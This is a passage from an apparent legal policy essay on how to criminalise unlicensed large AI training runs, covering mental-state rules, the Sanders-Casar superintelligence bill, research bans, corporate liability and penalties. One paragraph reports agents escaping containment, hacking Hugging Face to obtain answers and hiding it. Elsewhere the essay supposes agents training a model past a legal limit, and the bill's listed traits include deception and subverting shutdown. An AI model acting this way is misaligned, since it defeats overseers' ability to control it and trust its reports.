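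In drug cases, by contrast, most federal appeals courts do not require proof that a dealer knew the weight of the drugs, although the weight can greatly increase the sentence. But a dealer knows that any amount is illegal, while training is lawful below the threshold and becomes a felony only because of its size. The rifle is therefore the better comparison, and the prosecution should have to prove something about the defendant's awareness of the run's total size.

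The prosecution would not have to prove that an engineer knew exactly how much compute a run used. An engineer who knows that a run will use 5,000 chips for a month knows that it is far above 10^24 FLOP, even if she has never done the calculation. The prosecution would not normally have to prove that she knew the law either. In a 1971 case about hand grenades, the Supreme Court did not require proof that the owner knew they were unregistered, because nobody would be surprised to learn that grenades are regulated. A training run looks much less dangerous than a grenade, but a professional AI developer could hardly claim not to know about a treaty that shut down most of her industry.

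Linked runs make knowledge harder to prove. A secret project would presumably tell each person as little as possible. An engineer might launch the fortieth segment of a long run after her manager has told her that it is a small new model. If the offence requires knowledge of the run's total size, she is innocent because she does not know about the earlier segments, while the manager who keeps the tally is guilty. The contractor who cleaned the data and the technician who installed the chips may each know only about their own work.

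Two doctrines narrow this gap. The first is wilful blindness, which American courts treat as equivalent to knowledge. It applies when the defendant believed that a fact was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The second is recklessness, which applies when the defendant was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead. If the engineer noticed that her "new" model was already fluent in Portuguese and decided not to ask why, she was at least reckless, and perhaps wilfully blind.

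A recklessness standard gives junior staff a strong reason to ask questions, which would encourage the insider reports that enforcement depends on. But it also exposes them to prosecution for misjudging a situation that someone else designed to mislead them. One compromise is to apply the recklessness standard to people who control the budget or can see the whole project, and to require knowledge for everyone else.

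### Attempts, preparation and possession

A very large cluster can pass the threshold in an afternoon, so the police need to be able to make arrests before the run begins. Because American federal law has no general crime of attempt, Congress must add an attempt provision to each statute, as it did for chemical weapons.

To convict someone of an attempt, courts in the United States mostly look for a "substantial step" towards the crime. Buying chips would rarely qualify by itself, because companies buy them for many lawful reasons. Writing the configuration for an unlicensed run of 10^24 FLOP, loading the data and reserving the cluster probably would. English law sets a higher bar for attempt and requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", which might exclude everything short of starting the run. Parliament dealt with a similar gap in 2006 by creating a separate offence of preparing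 terrorist acts, and it could create a similar offence for preparing an illegal training run.

Preparatory offences should also allow a defence for people who stop before completing the crime. The Model Penal Code, a set of model rules that many American states have drawn on, gives one to anyone who voluntarily and completely abandons an attempt. In an AI statute, this defence would protect a team that changes its mind, stops the training run and deletes the half-trained model.

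Possession is easier to prove than either training or attempt, because a hidden cluster above the permitted size and a disk holding an illegally trained model's parameters are both physical objects. But dozens of existing models already exceed the threshold, and people all over the world have copied the open ones onto private computers. A ban on possessing any model above the threshold would make those people criminals as soon as it took effect. American courts have generally let legislatures ban possession of things that people acquired lawfully, as they did with alcohol in the 1920s, so a constitutional challenge might well fail. Limiting the offence to models trained after the statute takes effect would still be wiser.

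### Licences, exemptions and changes to the threshold

A training run that would otherwise be a crime can be legal if the developer has a licence. The MIRI draft lets inspectors approve runs below its top threshold, but nobody can license a larger one. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, first published more permissive model legislation in 2024. It sorted AI systems into tiers of concern and required government permits for the riskier ones, which would have allowed very large runs if the developer satisfied an official that they were safe enough.

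The statute should specify who has to prove whether a licence existed. English courts usually leave this to the defendant, who can easily produce the licence if there is one. The statute should also cover licensed developers who exceed their licence. A run can exceed its planned size by accident, for example when a fault forces the team to repeat a week of training. A short period in which developers could report an overrun without being prosecuted would keep honest mistakes out of court. Inspectors, police experts and anyone who copies an illegal model to hand it over as evidence also need an exemption.

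An official who can change the threshold can in effect change the crime, which American law allows within limits. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that lets the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug to avoid an imminent hazard, and it affirmed the convictions of a couple who had made one. But the Attorney General must publish a notice thirty days in advance, consider factors set by Congress, and answer to American courts. A statute that automatically adopted each new threshold from an international body would have none of these limits. Opponents would certainly challenge it, so it would be safer for a domestic agency to adopt each change by a published rule.

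### Defining the crime by what a model can do

All of this treats computation as a stand-in for danger. The alternative is to ban dangerous abilities directly, as Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to do in the United States with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. When they announced it on 3 September 2026, they had not yet released its full text, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted, so the early debate relied on a one-page summary. They introduced the bill on 23 September.

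The definition seems to have become narrower in those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks.

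The difference is large because the summary's wording would have banned systems that merely equal people at most work. The industry calls such systems artificial general intelligence, and several companies openly say they are building them. The phrase about easy modification would also have made a developer responsible for what strangers could do with a model, with little effort, after its release. Such modification is a real concern for models whose parameters anyone can download, but it is hard for a developer to predict.

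Both versions contain a second test, based on the ability to do catastrophic harm. The summary defines this as the ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the American government, while the bill, as Stan describes it, covers humanity's destruction or disempowerment. A jury could only assess this ability from expert opinion, because demonstrating it would mean causing the catastrophe.

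"Beats human performance" also does not specify which humans. If the comparison is with an average adult, a prosecutor could reasonably argue that the best models of 2026 already qualify on most written tasks. If it is with the leading expert in each field, the offence might not apply until very late in AI development. A statute could name particular tests and scores, but developers can train for a test, and a model's score may vary widely with the tools and instructions it gets.

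Timing is a worse problem, because developers sometimes discover an ability months after they finish a model. An offence that requires knowledge of a banned ability would therefore miss the decision to train, which is the one that matters. The bill deals with this through a compute limit, a list of early warning traits, and a mental element that includes recklessness.

The simplest way to define the crime is with a compute limit. Stan reports that the bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would immediately pause work on advanced AI, which the official section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold such systems would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed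 by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

This limit is ten times the MIRI draft's, and DeepSeek-V3's training run would fall below it. On MIRI's assumptions, 100,000 H100s would reach it in 28 hours, while 16 H100s would take about twenty years.

### The precursor traits and the dispute over them

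The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen, in a November 2026 critique in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Two are the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call reports three more: giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, gives as an example of what the ban would cover.

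Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. When the sponsors introduced it, they said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the list. Whether AI "greatly" accelerates research is debatable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. But Schlangen points out that the bill attaches no such qualifier to the word "automate".

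Based on the bill's wording, this objection looks correct, and the trait of deceiving humans may be broader still. In 2019, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook built Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, partly by bluffing, after training that cost about $150 in rented computing. Unless the bill's full definition of deception excludes games, these researchers would have risked liability under it.

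Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Combined with the words "could lead to", this means someone could commit a crime by consciously ignoring a risk that a system has a trait that might contribute to a superintelligence that does not exist yet. The ban on funding could make investors liable in the same way. Schlangen also found that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, but never defines the term.

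The sponsors would probably defend the coverage of existing systems, because they argue that companies have already lost control of some of them. Axios reports that in July 2026 over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. The senator's office adds that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. It also says that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their technology outran their safeguards, and the sponsors see the bill as only holding them to those promises.

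Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes supporting statements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, shares the concern and praised the sponsors, but called for a more measured approach.

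In the one-page summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. That suggests the sponsors expect most companies to repair their models and few people to go to prison. But a company still possesses a model while repairing it, and the prosecution of Carol Anne Bond showed that a criminal statute should not depend on prosecutors to be sensible about such cases. It would be better for these abilities to trigger regulation. A developer who found one would have to report it and follow the department's instructions, and the crime would be to hide it or carry on regardless.

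Casar now wants a narrower bill in the next Congress. Schlangen quotes him as saying that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement is a really important priority and might win some Republican support. The offence would then depend mainly on the missing definition of recursive self-improvement. A definition that includes every engineer who uses an AI model to write training code would cover more or less the whole industry, while one limited to systems that work with no human involvement would let a company comply by having someone click "approve".

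### A state bill about chatbots

Legislators can also define a training crime by what the developer trains the model to do. SB 1493, a Tennessee bill for the 2026 session, proposed to make it a felony to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide or homicide, provide emotional support through open-ended conversation, act as a companion, or simulate a human being in appearance, voice or mannerisms.

This purpose test works well for the first items. Few developers would have a good reason to train a chatbot to encourage suicide, and anyone who did so would leave evidence in the training data. The test works badly for the other items, because almost every general-purpose assistant learns to respond kindly to an unhappy user. The word "knowingly" does little to protect the developers of these assistants, since they know their assistants do this. The bill has no lower limit on size, so a student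 who fine-tunes a small model to be friendly could commit the same felony as a large company.

Tennessee's bill addresses harm to individual users, and its definitions would be of little use in a treaty. It is still a useful comparison because it fails in a different way from the others.

| | Size of run (MIRI draft) | Ability of model (Sanders-Casar) | Aim of training (Tennessee) |
|---|---|---|---|
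| When the developer can know | Before the run | Often only after it | Before the run |
| Main evidence | Logs, chips, electricity | Tests and expert opinion | Training data, internal messages |
| Lawful work it may catch | Large but harmless models | Models already in use | Ordinary assistants |
| Dangerous work it may miss | Small runs with better methods | Abilities that tests fail to reveal | Danger that nobody intended |

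The size of the run is the best of these starting points for defining a criminal offence, because a developer can know in advance whether a run is legal and a jury can decide the matter as a question of fact. A size limit misses small runs that use better methods, but requiring capability tests as a licence condition can help catch them. A wrong test result would then delay the developer rather than lead to a criminal record.

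### Making research a crime

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research to try to prevent the discovery of more efficient training methods. If someone discovered how to train a dangerous model with a hundredth of the computation, 16 chips could do in a week what now takes them two years, and no inspection system is likely to find every group of 16 chips.

A ban on research nonetheless differs from a ban on large runs because it restricts what people may find out and tell each other. The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which classes all information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as "restricted data" unless the government has declassified it. People call such information "born secret" because it is restricted as soon as it exists, even if a physicist works it out alone and no official has classified it. Disclosing it is a crime if the person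 intends to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or has reason to believe that the disclosure will do either.

Courts have seriously tested the rule only once, in the hydrogen bomb case, *United States v. The Progressive*. The journalist Howard Morland had worked out how the bomb works from public sources and interviews. In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, stopped the magazine from printing his article. Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought this case was different because the article contained technical information about weapons, and because the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed such orders. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war, which would be worse than the harm to free speech from wrongly stopping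 it.

His order lasted about six months. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher containing much of the same information. The government then abandoned the case, and the magazine ran the article in November. Both sides of an argument about AI research could cite this history. A judge accepted that technical knowledge can be dangerous enough to suppress, but he was a single trial judge, no higher court reviewed his decision, and the information was published anyway.

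AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that both strengthen and weaken the case for secrecy. Someone who knows a much better training method needs only some chips and electricity to use it, while a hydrogen bomb takes plutonium and a large industrial effort even for someone who knows how it works. But nuclear weapons research began inside government laboratories, and AI research is largely applied mathematics that universities teach to huge numbers of students. A better training method could also help a hospital train a model to read scans.

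A First Amendment challenge would be stronger against the ban's limits on publishing than against its limits on experiments. Running an experiment on a cluster is conduct, which the government can usually regulate for reasons unrelated to the ideas behind it, even if this makes some speech harder. Publishing the result is speech, even if what is published is source code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A ban on publishing a method because of what readers might learn from it would therefore face very demanding review.

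Supporters of a ban can cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped an American group from teaching designated terrorist organisations how to resolve disputes peacefully. They could argue that if the government can ban lessons in peaceful negotiation on national security grounds, it can also ban lessons in building superintelligence. But that law applied to training given to particular foreign organisations, while Article VIII would apply to a lecture given to anyone. The Court also stressed that people remained free to speak independently.

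A 1999 statute on bomb-making offers a narrower model. Under it, teaching someone to make an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction is a crime if the teacher intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knows that this particular student intends to use it for one. A similar AI offence would cover an expert who coached a team that she knew was planning an illegal run, but not an academic who published a paper for anyone to read. The offence would probably survive in court, but it would not restrict publication, which is the main way methods spread.

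Vagueness is a separate problem. American courts strike down criminal statutes that do not give ordinary people fair notice of what they prohibit. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes involved a "serious potential risk" of injury, because nobody could reliably say which crimes qualified. The MIRI draft's ban on research that would "dramatically reduce" the computation a model needs is open to the same challenge, as is the phrase "could lead to" in the Sanders-Casar bill. If ordinary progress already cuts the necessary computation by about a factor of three each year, it is unclear whether a dramatic reduction means a factor of two or ten. A researcher also cannot know how much computation a new method will save until she tries it, so her guilt could depend on the result.

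One reply is that courts are more forgiving of a statute when it punishes only people who knew what they were doing, and when those affected can ask an official for a ruling in advance. The MIRI draft's research division would help meet the second condition, because it would publish categories of banned work and answer questions. It would help more if the definition of the crime relied on the division. Congress could make it an offence to carry out work in a published category, or to continue after a written notice to stop, and leave everything else to civil regulation.

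The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 works in much this way. The government can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret, and the applicant commits a crime only by defying the order. Several thousand such orders are in force. The drawback is that the government has to know about a discovery before it can send a notice. Patent applicants disclose their inventions voluntarily, and an AI researcher who found a much cheaper way to train models would also have to disclose it before the government could send one.

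## Who can be charged and which penalties deter

Suppose a company without a licence rents 5,000 H100s from a cloud provider and spends about a week training a new model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit in the MIRI draft agreement. At least six parties were involved: the engineer who launched the run, the manager who approved it, the chief executive, the company, the cloud provider and the firm that sold the chips. To charge them, American prosecutors would mostly rely on doctrines that courts developed in cases against bootleggers, grocers and railways.

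### The engineer and the manager

The engineer is the simplest case. She entered the command that started the run, so she committed the offence directly, provided she knew how large the run would be. Her manager's orders are no defence, even if she would have lost her job for refusing. American and English courts generally excuse a crime committed under threat only if the threat was of death or serious injury.

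However, there may be no engineer at the keyboard if the company lets AI agents (programs that pursue a goal with little supervision) launch its training runs. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a "responsibility gap" in crimes that involve such agents. The law treats an AI system as property that cannot have a guilty mind, and the people around it can say they did not foresee what it would do. Krook mainly discusses agents that hire people for physical tasks, but the same gap could open here. If a manager told a team of agents to make a model as good as possible, and they trained it past the threshold overnight, nobody would have knowingly launched an illegal run. A recklessness standard would cover a manager who had noticed that risk and still gave the agents thousands of chips with no limit on computation.

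The manager in the original example approved the run but did not carry it out. Under federal law, anyone who aids or induces a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it, and so is anyone who causes an innocent person to do the forbidden act. A manager who lied to the engineer about the size of the run would be guilty even though the engineer was not. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an accomplice must learn the key facts early enough to walk away. A manager who thought she was approving a small run and learned its true size a week after it ended would have a good defence.

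Under English law, a person is an accomplice only if they intentionally assist or encourage the crime, but very little encouragement is enough. Krook cites *R v Gianetto* (1997), where the court gave the example of a man who hears of a plan to kill his wife and answers "oh goody". A manager who replied to a plan for an illegal run with a thumbs-up could therefore be liable as an accomplice.

Prosecutors can also charge conspiracy, even if no training has started. The general federal offence requires an agreement to commit a crime and one act towards it, such as reserving the chips, and carries up to five years in prison. In federal courts, each member is also liable for the foreseeable crimes the others commit to advance the plan. The rule comes from *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), in which Daniel Pinkerton was convicted of his brother's liquor tax offences even though he was in prison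 when his brother committed some of them. But a conspirator has to know what she is agreeing to, and in a secretive project only a few people might know enough.

### The chief executive

A chief executive who ordered or knowingly approved the run is guilty in the same way as the manager. The difficult case is an executive who knew nothing, perhaps because the staff took care not to tell him.

American law has an unusual rule for some industries, called the responsible corporate officer doctrine. To convict an executive, the government has to prove only that his position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct a violation, and that he failed to do so. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Food inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse and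 wrote to Park about it, and when they returned a few months later there were still signs of rats. Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted, but the Court upheld his conviction. He could have avoided it by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

Park's fine was $250, but penalties have occasionally been harsher. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, a father and son who ran a company whose eggs had given thousands of people salmonella. They had pleaded guilty as responsible officers without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

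The doctrine would partly suit an AI statute, because so few people at a company can commit 5,000 chips to a single project that the chief executive can reasonably be expected to know what they are doing. But courts have accepted it mainly for minor offences with short maximum sentences, so attaching a twenty-year felony to it would be risky. A sensible statute would create a serious felony for executives who knew about the run or consciously ignored the risk, and a lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of perhaps a year, for those who had the power to prevent it and failed to.

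Many British statutes already make a director guilty of the company's offence if the director consented to it or connived in it, and some extend this to neglect.

### The company

A company cannot act or form an intention by itself, so the law has to attribute an employee's conduct and state of mind to it. Since a 1909 case about illegal rebates on railway freight, American federal courts have treated a company as guilty of any crime that an employee commits within the scope of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Later courts applied this rule even when the employee had disobeyed company policy.

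Corporate liability partly solves what Krook and others call the problem of "many hands", where so many people contribute to a bad result that nobody seems responsible, because a prosecutor does not have to decide which manager was most to blame. But somebody must still have had the guilty knowledge. If one engineer knew about the first half of a long training run and another knew about the second, the company may argue that no single employee knew the run's total size. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. Other courts have been wary of this, so an AI statute should specify whether it is allowed.

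English law was traditionally much narrower. Prosecutors had to show that the company's "directing mind", usually a board member or chief executive, had the guilty state of mind. In 1971 the House of Lords held that a supermarket manager was too junior to count. The rule made large companies harder to convict than small ones, whose directors do more of the work themselves. Parliament relaxed it for economic crimes in 2023, so that a senior manager's guilt is enough.

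Parliament has also created offences of failing to prevent a crime. The first, in the Bribery Act 2010, makes a company guilty if someone acting on its behalf pays a bribe to benefit it. Prosecutors do not have to show that any director knew about the bribe. The company has a defence if it can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Similar offences now cover helping people evade tax and, since September 2025, fraud.

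An offence of failing to prevent an illegal training run would probably work well. A company with a good defence would have meters on its clusters, a second person to approve large jobs, and a running total of the computing power used for each model, all of which a treaty needs it to have. Whether the offence applies to a company should depend on how much computing power it controls, rather than on the size test in the fraud offence. That test covers only organisations that meet two of three criteria: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover, and more than £18 million in assets. An AI start-up with 80 employees, no revenue and a billion pounds' worth of chips would meet only one, so it would be exempt.

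### Cloud providers and chip sellers

Suppliers are harder to convict because they sell the same product to lawful customers. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the reversal of conspiracy convictions for people whose sugar, yeast and cans ended up with illegal distillers. Selling to customers he knew were making illegal liquor did not by itself make a seller part of their conspiracy.

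Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, the Court upheld the conviction of a company that sold morphine by mail to a doctor in South Carolina. An average doctor needed about 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but this one received 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. The Court gave weight to the quantity, the company's sales methods, and the fact that the law restricted morphine but not sugar.

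AI chips today are more like sugar, an ordinary good, but under a treaty that restricted large clusters they would become more like morphine, a controlled one. A cloud provider that rented 5,000 chips for a week to an unlicensed customer without asking questions would be in roughly the position of Direct Sales, the drug company convicted of conspiracy for supplying a doctor with large amounts of morphine. A shop that sold a customer eight chips would not be, unless it also sold eight to each of several of his relatives.

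A failure-to-prevent offence modelled on the Bribery Act would not cover the cloud provider, because it would make a company liable for people who act on its behalf, such as employees and agents, but not for its customers. The law would have to impose a separate duty on the provider to check its customers. A 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to assess customers who bought enough computation to train a very large model, with civil penalties for operators who failed to do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that year.

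The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill from an advocacy group, takes the opposite approach and exempts cloud providers, component suppliers and passive investors as long as they do not shape how the developer builds the model. This suits a law about compensating victims, because it puts the whole cost on the developer, who can do the most to make a model safe. It is less suited to enforcing a training limit, because the cloud provider can see how many chips a customer is using and can switch them off.

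### Strict liability

Strict liability means that a defendant is liable without proof of knowledge, recklessness or carelessness. The case for applying it to training runs is mostly practical. The developer controls the evidence of what its staff knew, and poor records make conviction harder. Strict liability would remove that advantage and give every company near the limit a reason to measure its computation accurately.

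The Future of Life Institute also makes a moral argument for strict liability. Its model bill treats developing the largest AI models as an abnormally dangerous activity. Anyone who carries out such an activity must pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were, because care cannot remove the risk and they profit from it. The bill also bars developers from arguing in their defence that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Krook similarly proposes strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks.

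The model bill applies only after a catastrophe, such as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of property damage within a year, so it would not cover an illegal run that has not yet hurt anyone. A treaty statute would have to impose strict liability for exceeding the treaty's threshold.

The objections to convicting people without proof of fault are strong when the penalty is prison. A team whose monitoring software miscounted would be as guilty as a team that hid its cluster in a warehouse. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 1985 that it is unconstitutional to imprison people for an offence that allows no defence of reasonable care. American courts are less strict about this, but in *Staples* the possible ten-year sentence was one of the U.S. Supreme Court's reasons for requiring proof of knowledge.

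Strict liability can also discourage reporting, which is a serious problem for a treaty that depends on insiders. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen pointed out in 1994 that a company liable for every crime its employees commit may decide not to look for those crimes, since whatever it finds becomes evidence against it. An engineer who discovers that she has innocently broken the law has the same reason to keep quiet.

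These objections apply much less to civil fines on companies. A reasonable compromise is to make companies strictly liable for fines, reduce the fines steeply for those that promptly report their own violations, and reserve prison for people who acted knowingly or recklessly.

### How large a penalty has to be

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating a potential offender as someone who compares costs and benefits. In its simplest form, the condition for deterring a crime is

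p × F > G

where p is the chance of punishment, F the size of the punishment and G the gain from the crime, with F and G in the same units. Suppose an illegal model would be worth $10 billion to its developer. The fine needed to deter the developer depends heavily on the chance of punishment.

| Chance of punishment | Fine needed to outweigh a $10 billion gain |
|---|---|
| 90% | over $11 billion |
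| 50% | over $20 billion |
| 33% | over $30 billion |
| 10% | over $100 billion |
| 1% | over $1 trillion |

If the government also confiscates the gain, the fine can be smaller, but the total penalty needed to deter a violation stays the same. At a 50 percent chance of punishment, a developer that would gain $10 billion must face a fine of more than $10 billion in addition to losing the gain.

Even a 50 percent chance of detection may be optimistic. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated that only about a third of frauds at large American companies are detected. An illegal run may be easier to detect than a fraud because it needs chips and electricity, or harder because it has no obvious victim to complain.

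Many firms could not pay $20 billion. A start-up with $5 billion in assets can lose no more than $5 billion, so no fine would deter it from pursuing a $10 billion gain, even if punishment were certain. Its investors would lose only their stakes, because shareholders are not liable for a company's debts. Fines are therefore least effective against small companies that are betting everything on one model, which are also the companies most tempted to break the law.

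The condition for deterrence depends on the offender's gain, not on the harm to others. That is fortunate, since no fine could match the harm from a catastrophe. The government can therefore also deter a crime by making it less profitable. An illegally trained model might be worth far less than $10 billion if nobody could lawfully sell, rent or use it.

### Penalties in current laws and bills

The fines in current AI laws are much too small to deter treaty violations, largely because those laws were written for a different purpose. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safeguards, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains, and requires them to disclose evidence of how they manage risk so that officials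 can check it.

The California Legislature's *California Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) sets the fines for SB 53. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its amended text, punishes much the same failures with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these fines. New York also forbids a large developer to build or operate a model covered by the act in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, a requirement somewhat like a licence.

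Both states reduced their maximum fines tenfold during negotiations. California cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by its legislature, and New York's legislature originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. Both laws apply these fines only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit, so the company in the example above would owe nothing.

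The European Union's AI Act allows larger fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks the rules for general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum rises to 7 percent or €35 million for a short list of banned practices, which does not include large training runs. A percentage of turnover deters a rich company better than a fixed sum, but even if a 3 percent fine were certain, it would outweigh a $10 billion gain only for a company with more than $333 billion in turnover. A start-up with no sales could be fined at most €15 million.

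SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would have tied fines to the cost of the computation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the maximum as 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Such fines would have been large for the models in that bill, which cost over $100 million to train, but they would be small for a training run at a treaty threshold. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours on the MIRI draft's assumptions. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $560,000, so the maximum fine for a first violation would be about $56,000.

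The Sanders-Casar bill is far harsher. The sponsors' one-page summary proposes up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies if they violate the bans or try to circumvent them. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the 20-year maximum would apply in some cases. Reason noted that the deployment ban also covers internal use, so a company could not escape it by keeping the system to itself. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison holds for some federal offences, but making an atomic weapon inside the United States carries a minimum of 25 years.

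| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | What it punishes |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | Failures of disclosure, reporting or a company's own safety framework |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Much the same failures |
| AI Act (European Union) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models |
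| Future of Life Institute model bill | $5 million per violation, with no limit for harm to critical infrastructure, plus damages to victims | Catastrophic harm |
| Sanders-Casar bill | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | Breaking or circumventing the bans and the pause |

Cappelletti thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. California may move sooner. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to recommend rules on independent verification, auditors inside companies and "kill switches". In November the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Moses expects the federal government, which has a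 litigation task force that targets California's AI laws, to resist any binding requirement.

### Prison, licence loss and dissolution

The main argument for prison is that a company can pay an executive's fine or insure him against it, but cannot serve his sentence for him. Prison also deters people who have no assets to lose. Suppose a lead engineer's shares would rise by $20 million if the illegal model succeeded, and she has a 50 percent chance of being punished. By Becker's condition, the punishment has to be worse for her than losing $40 million to deter her. A 20-year sentence would be enough if she would pay more than $2 million to avoid each year in prison, which most people with that much money probably would.

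Losing a licence hurts a company in proportion to its future business, which may be worth much more than its current cash. A regulator can also suspend a licence quickly, without proving a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The threat of losing the federal charter that Stan describes in the Sanders-Casar bill would matter a great deal to a company with millions of customers, but it would not deter a secret project that never applied for a charter.

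Dissolution goes further than a fine. MeriTalk describes this "corporate death penalty" as a legal action that cancels a company's charter and permanently ends its business. A company's wealth limits how much a fine can take, and dissolution only partly removes that limit, because the owners still cannot lose more than they invested. Dissolution also leaves behind the company's staff, chips and model, so the same people could start again under another name unless the government seizes the hardware, deletes the model and bars the executives from the industry. British courts can already ban a person from running any company for up to 15 years.

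The collapse of Arthur Andersen shows how punishing a company can harm bystanders. A jury convicted the accounting firm in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. Andersen had to give up auditing public companies, although nearly all of its roughly 28,000 employees in the United States had nothing to do with Enron. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm was left. American prosecutors became more willing to settle with large companies instead of convicting them. A penalty that prosecutors are afraid to use does not deter much, so dissolution should probably be reserved for companies that exist mainly to break the law or have broken it twice.

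### Certainty and severity

In Becker's formula, certainty and severity are interchangeable, because doubling either one doubles the expected punishment. Most criminologists think that certainty matters more. In a 2013 review, Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of being caught has a clear deterrent effect, but found little evidence that making long sentences longer adds much.

Part of the reason is impatience. If a person cares 10 percent less about each successive year, a 10-year sentence feels like about 6.5 years and a 20-year sentence feels like about 8.8. Doubling the sentence therefore adds only 35 percent to the deterrent, while doubling the chance of punishment adds 100 percent.

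More severe punishment does deter some crime. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years to life for a third felony. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that the law reduced felony arrests among those people by around 17 to 20 percent, which is modest for such a large increase in punishment.

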